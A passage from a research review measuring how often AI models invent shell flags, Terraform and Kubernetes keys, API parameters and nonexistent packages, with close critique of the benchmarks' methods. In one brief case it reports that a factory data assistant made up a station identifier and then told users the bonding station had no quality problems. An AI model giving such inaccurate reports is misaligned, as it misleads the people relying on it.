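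The researchers then had a language model compare each command with the documentation. The model rejected 53.8% of the drafts in the first round, though some of these used real flags that did not do what was requested. After further rounds of drafting and checking, they ran the surviving commands in a sandbox. Another 12% failed because the tool did not exist or an argument was invalid, errors the model had missed.

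Over half of the drafts were faulty, yet with the same kind of documentation, the open-weight models later wrote 73% of commands exactly. Part of the difference is probably due to selection, because the test kept only requests whose commands had passed the checks. Drafting also required the model to think of a dozen uses for every tool, including tools with few flags, which may have encouraged it to invent flags.

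*The Command Line GUIde* (2025) reports a similar problem in developing a graphical interface for shell commands. The developers gave a model a command's manual page and asked for a grammar, a formal description of every valid way to write the command. With simple prompting, the grammars had many errors and were unusable, even though most of the commands were simple. To get usable grammars, the developers had the model first write a set of valid example commands, then had AI agents repair each grammar until it accepted them. However, the model in the *Caruca* test extracted flags from manuals almost perfectly, so the task and the checks on the model's output evidently matter as well as the manual.

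Training on correct commands also helps, though less than providing documentation. Li and colleagues trained RedSage, a small security model, on 3,504 requests paired with their commands. They first trained it to imitate the correct answers, then rewarded it for matching the tool, flags and positional arguments. When the model was given only the request, its flag score rose from 42.4% to 56.1%. When it was also given the documentation, it scored 85.0% before this training, 86.5% after both stages and 90.5% after imitation alone.

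### Ordinary shell and cloud commands

Administrators more often ask about common programs, which appear in far more training text than most of Kali's tools. Assistants probably invent flags for these programs less often, but there is very little direct evidence, and Althoubi's sample of 42 valid commands is too small to settle the question.

Larger tests check whether a command does the job. *Local LLMs for NL2Bash* (Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens, 2026) tested 22 small and medium-sized open models on 300 everyday tasks in Bash, the usual Linux shell. The tasks came from *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025), which judges a command by comparing its effect with that of a known solution. With a basic prompt, the models solved 61% of the tasks on average, and the best solved 82%. Each model had three turns and saw the output of its earlier commands. A model could therefore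 invent a flag, read the error message and correct the command, so the 61% does not measure how often that happened.

Documentation hardly helped in this test. When a search program picked two manual pages for each task, the average success rate fell to 56%. The search found a relevant page in only 23% of cases. Relevant pages improved performance by 3.6%, while irrelevant ones reduced it by 6.4%. Even when Jacobs and colleagues made sure the pages were relevant, the average was 62%.

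Two differences from KaliBench probably explain this. Models already know the flags of common programs such as `find`, so a manual adds little, and many of their failures concern the task itself. Jacobs and colleagues also cut long pages short, as Li and colleagues did, and they say their simple search method limits what they can conclude. For an administrator, documentation is likely to be most useful for unfamiliar tools, provided it is the right documentation.

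*Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (Hsieh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used 200 commands from Google Cloud's command-line tool, renamed so that no model could have seen them in training. The test had 50 questions, each needing at least two commands. The model gpt-3.5-turbo had an F1 score of 13% without documentation and 45% with it. Giving it worked examples instead of documentation raised the score to at most 19%.

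In one case, the examples did not cover the flag `--port`, and the model wrote `-P`, a real flag that sets the port in the file-copying program `scp`, rather than inventing one. The models in this experiment are now very old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The design is still useful because it separates a model's recall from its use of the text it is given.

Some studies count invalid commands, which comes closer to measuring invented flags. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) ran an agent based on GPT-4o on a test network and found that 35.9% of its commands were invalid. Some had invented parameters. For example, the agent added `--dev eth1` to make a program use a particular network card, although the program had no such flag. Others left out required options, misused programs with complicated syntax, or opened an interactive program that waited for input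 until the ten-minute time limit. The 35.9% is therefore another upper limit on the share of commands with invented flags, and it comes from a model that is now several generations old.

Counting failed commands would not show how often assistants invent flags either. *QuoteBench* (2026) has 56 Bash tasks that test difficult quoting, such as file names with unusual characters. Between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failed runs ended with exit code zero, which signals success, but left the wrong result. Relying on exit codes would miss those failures, and failures that did return an error code could have many causes besides an invented flag. A researcher would have to read the error messages, as Li and colleagues did when they cleaned their benchmark.

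Error messages may also be why agents often recover from such mistakes. *ReTerm* (2026) describes an agent trained to correct its own errors in a terminal. The agent recovered more often from invalid commands and wrong arguments than from any other kind of error, and its recovery rate for the other kinds was 32% or lower. A score for the finished task therefore does not reflect many of the wrong flags an agent tries.

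The evidence is weakest for PowerShell, the shell that many Windows administrators use, because there appears to be no published count of invented parameters in AI-written PowerShell commands. In 2024, Vo and colleagues tested models on Bash and PowerShell commands for repairing IT incidents, and *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* (2025) reuses their 150 Bash tasks. Both studies run the commands and check the results, so they measure whether the commands work, not whether each flag exists.

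People also get flags wrong. Microsoft's Azure command-line tool has more than 3,600 commands, with an average of ten parameters each. According to *Generating Examples From CLI Usage* (2022), user mistakes cause up to 22% of Azure command failures. These mistakes include wrong parameter names, wrong values and incompatible combinations. The 22% is a share of failures, so it cannot be compared with the rates for models, which are shares of all commands.

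## How often do they invent configuration keys?

The most detailed count of invented configuration keys is for Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources such as servers and databases from text files. In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write Terraform files for 458 tasks. Terraform rejected 474 names in those files, and they classed 455 of them as never having existed. That count is probably too high, because their method also counts real keys in the wrong place as invented. Newer models write valid Terraform much more often, but the studies that tested them did not count their invented keys.

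### What Terraform rejected

A Terraform file mostly describes resources. Each resource has a type, such as `aws_route53_record` for an entry in Route 53, Amazon's domain name service. It contains arguments, which are keys with values, and blocks, which group further arguments. Each cloud company has a plug-in, called a provider, that supplies the schema listing the supported names. Terraform reports an error for any name missing from the schema, so researchers can count unsupported names from the error messages instead of reconstructing a list from help text, as they do for command-line flags.

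The tasks came from IaC-Eval, a benchmark that Kon and colleagues published in 2024. Each task has a request in plain English and a policy, a small program that checks whether the file describes what the user asked for. Nekrasov and colleagues first had to repair the benchmark, because only 59% of its reference solutions passed Terraform's planning step and 117 of the 458 policies contained errors or were too strict. They also replaced Amazon's live services with an emulator so that tests could not create real resources.

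GPT-4o received only the request and wrote 458 files. Of these, 288 (62.9%) failed technical validation, in which Terraform loads the provider and works out what it would create. Another 46 were valid but did not meet the request, and the remaining 124 (27.1%) succeeded. The 288 failed files produced 774 errors.

| Error | Count | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported argument | 326 | 42.1% |
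| Missing required argument | 140 | 18.1% |
| Unsupported block | 104 | 13.4% |
| Missing required block | 64 | 8.3% |
| Nonexistent resource type | 44 | 5.7% |
| All others | 96 | 12.4% |

Only 12 of the errors broke Terraform's syntax. GPT-4o could write the language but often did not know which keys a resource accepts.

The percentages are shares of errors, not of keys. The rate per key is unknown because Nekrasov and colleagues did not count the keys that GPT-4o wrote. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the average length of an IaC-Eval solution as 42 lines. If GPT-4o's files were about that long, they had roughly one unsupported name for every 41 lines. Many lines only open or close a block, so the rate per key would be higher than one in 41.

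The number of files with at least one unsupported name is also missing. No file had more than 17 errors, so the 474 unsupported names must have come from at least 28 files. The share of affected files was therefore between 6% and 63%.

### Outdated, misplaced or invented?

An unsupported name may be one the provider used to accept. To find such names, Nekrasov and colleagues searched the June 2017 to April 2025 entries in the Amazon provider's changelog, the developers' record of what changed in each release. The search had three steps.

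1. Take the resource type and the rejected name from the error message.
2. Look for changelog entries that mention both.
3. If such an entry contains the word "deprecated", class the name as outdated. Otherwise, class it as never documented.

| Rejected name | Outdated | Classed as invented | Invented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 17 | 309 | 94.8% |
| Blocks | 2 | 102 | 98.1% |
| Resource types | 0 | 44 | 100% |

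The researchers concluded that GPT-4o was fairly accurate about which names the provider had removed, and that most of the unsupported names were hallucinations. The second conclusion does not follow from the search, because a real argument in the wrong block also produces an "unsupported argument" error. The changelog would not normally list that argument as deprecated, so the rule would class it as invented even though it is only misplaced.

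An example in the paper shows the problem. In a resource of type `aws_route53_record`, Terraform reported that an argument named `set_identifier` "is not expected here". The name is almost certainly real, because Route 53 needs an identifier to tell apart records that share a name and split traffic by weight. The message is about the argument's position, and Terraform names the outer resource even when the fault is in a block inside it. This constructed fragment would probably produce the same error:

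```
resource "aws_route53_record" "weighted_record" {
  name = "shop.example"
  type = "A"

  weighted_routing_policy {
    weight         = 90
    set_identifier = "replica-1"
  }
}
```

The fix would be to move `set_identifier` out of the inner block. Nekrasov and colleagues used the message to illustrate how they labelled errors, and did not say how the changelog search classified it. It would be among the 309 unless a changelog entry called the argument deprecated.

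The rule can also misclassify names that the changelog does mention. Read literally, it would count an argument as never documented if the entry said the developers had "removed" it or had added it in a later release. A name that disappeared before June 2017 would have no entry.

Nekrasov and colleagues could have searched the provider's schema for each rejected name to see whether it existed elsewhere in the same resource, in another resource or nowhere. For another part of the study, they had extracted the schema for 199 resource types, with 1,875 top-level arguments and 2,519 arguments inside blocks. Without such a search, 309 is best treated as an upper limit on the number of invented arguments. The figure of 44 for resource types is more reliable, because a resource type cannot be in the wrong block, but some of those names could still belong to another provider or a later release.

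Outdated names were probably more common than the 19 counted in the table, because deprecated names cause no error until a major release removes them. Nekrasov and colleagues found some of these at the next stage, where 10 of the 42 errors they identified in valid files came from outdated resources.

### What happened when GPT-4o had the schema

Nekrasov and colleagues then repeated the test on 457 of the tasks, this time with documentation. In the simplest version, a search program added the five most relevant excerpts from the provider's manual to each request. In the others, the program used the search only to identify the relevant resource types, then supplied their entries from a structured database of arguments and blocks. Three variants of the database method added more detail.

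| What GPT-4o received | Valid files | Valid files that met the request | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 37.2% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| Five excerpts from the manual | 70.2% | 74.8% | 52.5% |
| Schema entries | 80.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| Schema entries with relevant optional settings | 84.2% | 74.0% | 62.4% |
| The same, with descriptions by a language model | 83.2% | 75.3% | 62.6% |
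| Schema entries with linked resources | 80.3% | 75.2% | 60.4% |

The paper's abstract and introduction do not match these results. The abstract gives 75.3% as the rate of technical success, but in the results that is the share of valid files that met the request. The best rate of technical success was 84.2%. For overall success, the abstract gives 62.6% and the introduction gives 60.4%. Both figures are in the table, for different variants, and 62.6% is the best result.

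Adding documentation to the request removed most of the unsupported names. With the request alone, the researchers attributed 502 errors to wrong facts, most of them unsupported names. That count fell to 136 with documentation excerpts and 61 with schema entries. In ten failed files that the researchers examined from the variant with optional settings, 70% of the remaining factual errors concerned resources that the search had not found, so GPT-4o had no documentation for them.

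The share of valid files that met the request hardly changed. A schema lists the names that exist, but the model still has to work out which ones the user needs. When asked for a "serverless" cluster of Amazon's messaging service, GPT-4o wrote `aws_msk_cluster`, a real resource type, instead of `aws_msk_serverless_cluster`. In another file, it chose the right resource but left out the line that would make it a web server, although the request had mentioned one.

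That comparison may understate the benefit, because the additional valid files were probably for harder tasks. On the 134 tasks where GPT-4o wrote a valid file both with and without the excerpts, the excerpts significantly improved its chance of meeting the request. Schema entries brought no significant improvement on the 150 tasks where the same comparison was possible. Adding entries for linked resources helped with some complicated requests but led GPT-4o to add unnecessary parts to simple ones.

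### Newer models on Terraform

Two 2026 studies tested newer models. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) updated 186 of the IaC-Eval tasks to current versions of Terraform and the Amazon provider. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) used 17 IaC-Eval tasks about storage, encryption keys and networks. It varied the prompts and repeated each one five times, producing 510 files per model. Both studies ran `terraform validate`, which checks a file against the schema without planning any changes.

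| Study | Model | Files that passed validation |
|---|---|---|
| Jouini | GPT-4o | 59.1% |
| Jouini | GPT-5.4 | 84.9% |
| Vargas and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 85.3% |
| Vargas and colleagues | Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% |
| Vargas and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% |

As with the shell commands, the failures show only that at most about 15% of GPT-5.4's files, and at most about 20% of those from the other two newer models, contained an invented argument. All three models now have successors.

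The true shares are probably much lower. According to Vargas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 failed mostly because their files referred to a resource that the file never defined. The type and argument in such a file can both be real. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two of the smaller models tended to write outdated syntax, such as versioning settings that version 4 of the provider had removed from the storage-bucket resource. Outdated names may therefore be more common than the changelog search suggests, although the models differ and Vargas and colleagues give no counts for these failures.

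In Jouini's test, GPT-4o wrote a file that passed both validation and planning for 95 of the 186 tasks (51%), compared with 37% in the earlier study by Nekrasov and colleagues. The studies used different tasks, software versions and prompts, so comparing GPT-5.4 with the older GPT-4o result would exaggerate the progress between the two models. Within Jouini's test, the share of files that failed validation fell from 41% with GPT-4o to 15% with GPT-5.4.

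GPT-4o's result was also poor for its time. Zhang and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5, another 2024 model, wrote valid Terraform for 79.7% of IaC-Eval tasks at the first attempt. They checked only syntax in that test, so the standard may have been lower.

Jouini also checked failed files by hand and counted those with a "self-defined property", meaning a key the model had made up. The counts cover GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model, but not GPT-5.4.

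| Model and help given | Made-up key | Share of 186 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, one worked example and no documentation search | 51 | 27% |
| Qwen, documentation and improved instructions | 20 | 11% |
| Qwen, documentation and up to three retries | 27 | 15% |
| GPT-4o, documentation and up to three retries | 2 | 1% |

For GPT-4o, this is the lowest measured rate of invented keys, but few users would see such answers. The count leaves out any key that the model invented and then corrected after an error message. The figures for Qwen without retries are closer to what a user would get from a single answer, but Qwen is a much weaker model.

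Jouini's category may also include misplaced keys. An automatic method for improving the model's instructions produced rules from errors made during training. One rule is to put a messaging cluster's monitoring settings under `open_monitoring`, not `broker_node_group_info`. These settings are real, but the model had repeatedly put them in the wrong block.

### CloudFormation and Kubernetes

Zhang and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on 153 tasks in CloudFormation, Amazon's system for describing cloud resources in files. They checked the files with a linter (a program that finds mistakes) and real deployments. After each failure, the model received feedback and tried again.

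Disallowed properties accounted for 6.44% of all errors the linter reported. Claude 3.5 caused 37 of these errors, and the other five models averaged 101 each. Zhang and colleagues explain that some of the properties did not exist and others belonged to a different Amazon service, but they counted both kinds together.

The 6.44% cannot show whether models invent fewer keys for CloudFormation than for Terraform, where unsupported names made up 61% of GPT-4o's errors, because the two percentages are shares of very different totals. The counts for each model imply that the CloudFormation test produced roughly 8,400 errors in 918 combinations of model and task. These include complaints about extra spaces and failures that appeared only when Amazon tried to create the resources. A model could also repeat the same mistake in several attempts.

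For Kubernetes, the published results again give only an upper limit. In *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation*, Kozachok, Bakaev and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model (1.5 billion parameters) on manifests that had passed several automatic checks. One check was `kubeconform` in strict mode, which rejects fields that are not in the Kubernetes schema. Without strict mode, an invented field could pass this check.

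On 200 test requests, 183 of the model's manifests passed every check, so at most 17 (8.5%) contained an unknown field. The researchers did not count unknown fields separately, but they describe two of the remaining mistakes, and neither is an invented field. In one, the model put `volumeMounts`, a real field, in the wrong part of the manifest. In the other, it left out the required field `verbs`.

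Formatting caused many of the model's earlier failures. When Kozachok and colleagues forbade explanations outside the YAML and allowed longer answers, the pass rate rose from 82% to 91% without further training. The test requests came from the same artificial source as the training data, so real questions would probably be harder.

Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026), in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, asked models to repair security problems in 10,000 existing configuration files. When GPT-5.4 received only the faulty file, 30.5% of its results fell into the category "not parsed". The share was 1.5% when it also received the type of problem and a description of it. These failures could include invented fields, broken indentation or missing fields. The researchers don't count these separately or say whether their schema check rejected unknown fields.

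In a further test, Ghorab and colleagues added a program that corrects files to fit the schema, partly by deleting invalid sections. This raised GPT-5.4's rate of successful repairs from 90.6% to 98.6%. But the final files can't be used to count invented fields, because the program may have deleted some before anyone could record them.

### Ansible, server files and desktop menus

None of these figures covers Ansible, a tool that configures servers from YAML files. Nekrasov and colleagues describe earlier Ansible research that relied mainly on BLEU, a score for how closely an answer's wording matches a reference solution. The score can be high despite an invented key, or low just because a correct answer lists its keys in a different order. Nekrasov and colleagues also describe a system whose Ansible scripts often contained hallucinations, but they give no count.

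The results also provide little evidence about ordinary server configuration, such as an nginx file. nginx has far fewer keys and a much shorter manual than Amazon's Terraform provider, which covers more than 1,000 resource types, so an assistant may know nginx's keys better. A researcher could test this much as for Terraform, by loading each answer into the right version of nginx, recording which directives it rejects as unknown, and checking those names against other modules and releases.

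Answers about desktop programs are harder to check. If an assistant tells the user to open a menu and tick a box that does not exist, there is no file to validate and no error message. Someone would have to follow the instructions in the right version of the program or compare them with a complete list of its menus.

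## How often do they invent API parameters and fields?

The rate depends mainly on how common the API is and whether the model can see its schema. The strongest model in most of the published tests is GPT-4o, from 2024. Without the schema, it invented about 5% of the parameters it wrote in requests to four web services. In a different test, with the schema in its input, the smaller GPT-4o mini invented a parameter name in at most 0.2% of cases. Researchers have rarely tested newer models for this.

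### Binding a call to a stub

The most useful method comes from CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Amazon and Microsoft cloud tasks. Jain and colleagues used it to test StarCoder2-3B and eleven other models. Each task is an unfinished Python program that loads the cloud company's library, describes the next step in a comment, and stops just before the API call. The model then writes the call.

To check the answer, the researchers build a stub, an empty function with the same name and parameters as the real one. They then try to match every argument in the model's call to one of the stub's parameters.

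One task concerns Amazon's service for adding and removing servers automatically. The program has to tell the service that a setup step has finished. CodeGemma-7B, a small Google model, wrote this call (with shorter values here):

```
client.complete_lifecycle_action(
    LifecycleHookName="hook",
    AutoScalingGroupName="group",
    LifecycleActionResult="CONTINUE",
    LifecycleHookToken="token",
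)
```

A stub for the function looks like this, where `=None` marks an optional parameter:

```
def complete_lifecycle_action(*, LifecycleHookName,
        AutoScalingGroupName, LifecycleActionResult,
        LifecycleActionToken=None, InstanceId=None):
    pass
```

The first three arguments match, but Amazon's name for the fourth is `LifecycleActionToken`. Python reports an error, and the test counts the call as invalid. The call would have passed without the fourth argument, since the function requires only the other three.

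A successful binding proves only that the parameter names exist and no required argument is missing. The argument `LifecycleActionResult="FINISH"` would bind, although Amazon accepts only `CONTINUE` and `ABANDON`. Many cloud parameters take nested fields, and a stub that lists only the outer parameters cannot detect an invented field inside one.

### Common and rare calls

Jain and colleagues counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. They called a function common if it appeared more than 100 times and rare if it appeared 10 times or fewer.

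| Model | Valid calls, common functions | Valid calls, in between | Valid calls, rare functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.4% | 37.3% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |

The small model handled common functions well, but even GPT-4o failed on most of the rare ones, which it had probably seldom seen in training.

For rare functions, at most 21% of GPT-4o's answers called the right function but invented a parameter for it. That figure covers all answers that called the right function with the wrong arguments, including those that left out something required. Another 33% called a function that does not exist, and 8% called a real function that was wrong for the task.

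These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and nobody appears to have published CloudAPIBench results for later models. GPT-5.4's improvement on Terraform suggests newer models would do better. But the best 2026 model in Churilov's test invented package names about as often as the best 2024 model.

### When documentation helps and when it hurts

To find out which parts of the documentation help, Jain and colleagues gave StarCoder2-3B different amounts of it:

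| Added to the request | Average length in tokens | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.8% |
| Function name | 36 | 52.7% |
| Name and description | 79 | 53.2% |
| Name and list of parameters | 53 | 86.8% |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.8% |

Most of the gain came from the list of parameters. The full documentation was 13 times as long and added only two points.

In that experiment, the model always received the right page. A real search program sometimes finds the wrong one, so the researchers also tested a search that returned one page, which was the right one half the time. In a third condition, the program searched only when the model seemed to need help.

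| What GPT-4o received | Common | In between | Rare | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| A page every time, right half the time | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% | 51.4% |
| A page only when needed, from the same search | 94.1% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

When GPT-4o was given a page for every question, it scored close to 50% on all three groups, which is about how often the page was the right one. It was probably following whichever page it received, even for functions it could already use correctly. The prompt encouraged this with an instruction to use the information as a reference, and allowing the model to ignore irrelevant pages might have reduced the harm. With StarCoder2-3B, the search lowered the score on common functions unless it found the right page more than 80% of the time.

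In the selective version, the model first writes a call without documentation. The program then retrieves a documentation page if the function's name is missing from an index of real functions or if the model gave any part of the name a probability below 0.8, and the model writes the call again. GPT-4o's calls triggered retrieval for 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones.

Both triggers check only the function's name, and nothing else in the procedure checks `LifecycleHookToken`. CodeGemma's call would therefore have gone through unchanged if the model was confident about `complete_lifecycle_action`. An index that also listed parameters could catch this kind of mistake.

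### A company's own code

Functions in private code are an extreme case of rarity, because they are usually absent from a public model's training data. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on completing 200 code snippets from an internal project at Huawei. Half the snippets needed a call to a public library, and the other half needed a call to the project's own code. On average, the models hallucinated 12.75% of the calls to public libraries and 85.25% of the calls to the project's own code.

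Each group had only 100 calls, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% Wilson intervals are far apart, at about 8% to 21% and 77% to 91%. The more serious limits are that all the snippets came from one project and that the models are now old and had at most 13 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also count misuse of real functions as hallucination, so some of these calls may contain no invented name.

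In one example from a public project, a model wrote `getReact()` where the class has a method called `willReact()`. The guess was reasonable because the class also has `setReact`, and programmers often pair a "set" method with a "get" method.

Giving the models a list of valid calls reduced the average rate for the project's own code to 44%. That is still much worse than StarCoder2-3B's result with a parameter list, although the tasks and models differ. An administrator who asks about an in-house tool is likely to get more inventions than one who asks about a public cloud service, and pasting in the tool's documentation may not remove them all.

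### Requests to web services

Programs often contact a web service without using a library. They send the request to an endpoint, which is the combination of a web address and a method such as GET (to read) or POST (to create). The request's parameters can be in its address, headers, or body.

To create a calendar in Google Calendar, for example, a program sends a POST request to `/calendar/v3/calendars`, with the calendar's name in a body field called `summary`. A model that wrote `name` instead would have invented a field. If it sent the request to `/calendar/v3/createCalendar`, it would have invented an endpoint.

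In *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2025) tested for both kinds of error on 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of Asana (a project-management service), Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. They ran the models' JavaScript code in an environment that intercepted each request before it reached the internet, then compared the request with the service's published schema. The models had no documentation. In one version of the test, the models wrote the whole request, and in the other they received the correct endpoint and only had to add the parameters.

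| Measure | GPT-4o | Code Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole request:** correct | 60% | 30% |
| Address not in the schema | 9% | 15% |
| Method not defined for that address | 7% | 10% |
| **Parameters only:** correct | 77% | 40% |
| Requests that broke the schema | 9% | 23% |
| Parameters not in the schema | 5% | 9% |

The shares of correct requests cover all tasks, while the other rows cover only code that ran. Code Llama 70B was the best open model. Among the other open models that produced working code, up to 39% of addresses and up to 31% of parameters were invalid.

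GPT-4o's 5% is the closest thing to a rate of invented parameters, but it combines body fields with headers and other parameters. Most endpoints require the same `Authorization` header, which is easy to get right and probably lowers the figure. The rate for body fields alone could therefore be higher.

The test gives obscure endpoints as much weight as popular ones, although real users would use them less. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 24 open models, added 28 tasks based on code from public GitHub projects. When the models wrote whole requests, they got an average of 47% right on the GitHub tasks and 13% on the original ones. They invented endpoints at similar rates, in 29% of requests on the GitHub tasks and 31% on the original ones. When the models were given the endpoint, 20% of their requests on the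 GitHub tasks contained an invented parameter, compared with 39% on the original tasks. However, several of the GitHub tasks were easier because they needed no further parameters.

The results also seem sensitive to details of the test. On the same set of tasks, GPT-4o scored 77% for adding parameters in the first study and 59% in the second. Maninger and colleagues attribute differences from their earlier results to minor changes in the prompt and software, but this difference of 18 percentage points is large.

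The follow-up also tested the models with documentation, using a search program that gave them descriptions of five endpoints. The right endpoint was among the five 95% of the time. On the original tasks, the documentation cut invented endpoints by 82% and requests with invented parameters by 60%. But when the models already had the endpoint, the share of correct requests hardly changed, because the models now added real parameters that the task did not call for. One was Asana's `opt_pretty`, which makes responses easier for people to read and is available on every endpoint.

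This helps explain why documentation looked so much more useful in CloudAPIBench, where a call with an unnecessary optional parameter still binds to a stub. The web test requires the parameters to match the expected request.

The researchers also tried constrained decoding, in which a program blocks any token that would take the request outside the schema. By design, this eliminated invented endpoints and parameters. With the endpoint supplied, the average share of correct requests rose from 26% to 57%, so more than four in ten were still wrong despite having no invented names. The method itself caused some of these failures, since the share of code that ran fell from 98% to 85%.

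### When the assistant has the schema

An assistant that can use tools, such as a weather service or a company database, normally receives each tool's schema along with the user's request. Models seldom invent parameter names in this setting.

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, took 600 correct sequences of tool calls for each of four models, altered the documentation, the user's request or the tools' output in 15 ways, and recorded the errors that followed. The models invented a parameter name in 0% to 3.67% of cases, depending on the model and the alteration. The rate was highest for Qwen2.5-Plus after the researchers swapped the descriptions of two parameters. For GPT-4o mini, it never exceeded 0.17%, or one case in 600.

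Other errors were much more common. GPT-4o mini left out information in 5% to 15% of cases and gave values that did not fit the task in 14% to 51%. The worst results came when the researchers removed a detail from the user's request and the model supplied one itself.

A schema that accepts any text as a value does little to prevent invented values. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory data assistant, based on the open model Qwen3-32B, that had to supply machine identifiers. In 72 tool calls, it made up 43% of the identifiers. In one case, it searched for a station called `BOND-1`, found no records, and reported that the bonding station had no quality problems, when the bonding station had the worst record on the production line that week.

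Published tables of tool-calling errors can mislead readers about how common invented parameters are. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) reports that "extra" parameters made up 9% to 41% of the parameter errors of seven small open models. These percentages are shares of errors, not of calls, and an extra parameter can be a real one that the task did not need.

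*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,801 actions in 4,398 attempts by SWE-agent, a program that lets a model repair software. In 1,220 of those actions (1.0%), the agent broke the schema of its own tools. Another 1,677 (1.4%) relied on a function or other name that was not available in the code. The first group can include errors other than invented parameters, so 1.0% is an upper limit for invented tool parameters.

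The schema errors came from only 101 attempts, about twelve in each, so a few agents must have made such mistakes repeatedly. Failed attempts were overrepresented, at 81% of the sample. The rate of schema errors in successful attempts was 0.1%.

### What newer models do under pressure

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) tested the newest models in this group of studies. It gave ten models 60 prompts designed to provoke invalid tool calls, in two settings. In one, the provider's software enforced the schema. In the other, the prompt only described the tools, and the model wrote the call as ordinary JSON. The table shows five of the models.

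| Model | Invalid calls, schema enforced | Made no call, schema enforced | Invalid calls, schema only described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 70% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 75% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2% | 65% | 17% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 17% | 5% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 15% | 55% |

All percentages are of the 60 prompts. The prompts were adversarial, so the figures are much higher than an ordinary user would see. With an enforced schema, the Claude models' low rates are partly due to refusals, although none of the calls they did make was invalid.

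Iyer concludes that the setting matters more than the model. The table only partly supports this, since Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with the schema enforced, and the models differ widely within each setting.

At most 138 of the 322 invalid calls by all ten models, fewer than half, had an undeclared or missing parameter. Another 37 named a tool that did not exist, and at least 147 had a value of the wrong type, such as "all of it" for an amount of money. All eight of Claude Opus 4.8's errors were values of the wrong type, so it invented no parameter names. But it made only about 60 calls across the two settings, so the 95% Wilson interval for its rate of invented names extends to about 6%.

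## What happens when the question assumes a setting that does not exist?

Open-weight models accept the false assumption more often than not. Dasu and colleagues gave 17 such models 270 impossible programming requests, many of which named software that does not exist. The models wrote ungrounded code for 54% of the requests and refused 31%. But few of the requests concerned settings, and there appears to be no published count of invented options or menu paths in real support conversations.

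### Two kinds of false assumption

Someone who asks a support service "Which option turns this on?" assumes that such an option exists. Linguists call this kind of built-in assumption a presupposition. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) gives the example "Who is the king of France now?", which presupposes that France has a king.

Sometimes a user asks which setting turns on a feature that the software lacks, as in "Which nginx directive emails me before my certificate expires?" nginx has no such directive. A good answer would say so and suggest a separate monitoring tool instead of making up a name.

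At other times the user already has a setting's name, perhaps from a forum post or another assistant, and asks, "Where do I put `ssl_enable on;`?" nginx never had that directive, so an assistant that explains where the line goes gives a wrong answer.

Smith, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who work on PETSc, a library for large scientific calculations, describe a question of this second kind in *AI Assistants to Enhance and Exploit the PETSc Knowledge Base*. In January 2025, they asked a paid version of ChatGPT what `KSPBurb` does. PETSc has no solver of that name, but the name follows the pattern of its real ones, and ChatGPT described it as a variant of an established method for solving equations. Later versions did better. This example illustrates the problem, but it is only one question, and about a solver, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

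According to Smith and colleagues, when a user's first message is vague or uses the wrong terms, PETSc's developers often ask for clarification.

### How models handled impossible requests

Dasu, Kundu and Tan wrote their 270 requests by hand, in six programming languages, and attached a note to each explaining why nobody could meet it. Some requests ask for something that theory rules out, such as an exact count of the different items in a data stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others name a plausible package, compiler flag, protocol or language feature that does not exist. The rest include misspelled package names and altered versions of well-known problems.

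Claude Opus 4.6 read each answer with the note and classified it as a hallucination, a refusal or correct. An answer counted as a hallucination if the model warned that a package might not exist but used it anyway, and as correct if the model corrected a misspelled name and used the real package. Correct answers make up the remaining 15%.

One request mentioned `dotenv-vault-lite`, an invented JavaScript package for loading a program's settings from a file, and 16 of the 17 models treated it as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test, gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. The options included `path`, `encoding` and `debug`, which are real options of `dotenv`, an existing package with a similar name, so such an answer can look convincing to someone who knows the real package.

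Of the hallucinations, 66% came with no caveat. That is about 36% of all the impossible requests, so a user was slightly more likely to get an invented answer with no caveat than a refusal. In an earlier version of the study, with twelve models, another 20% of hallucinations included a warning about the problem, but the model wrote the code anyway. The two oldest models gave such warnings in only 4% of their hallucinations, compared with 43% for the three best models.

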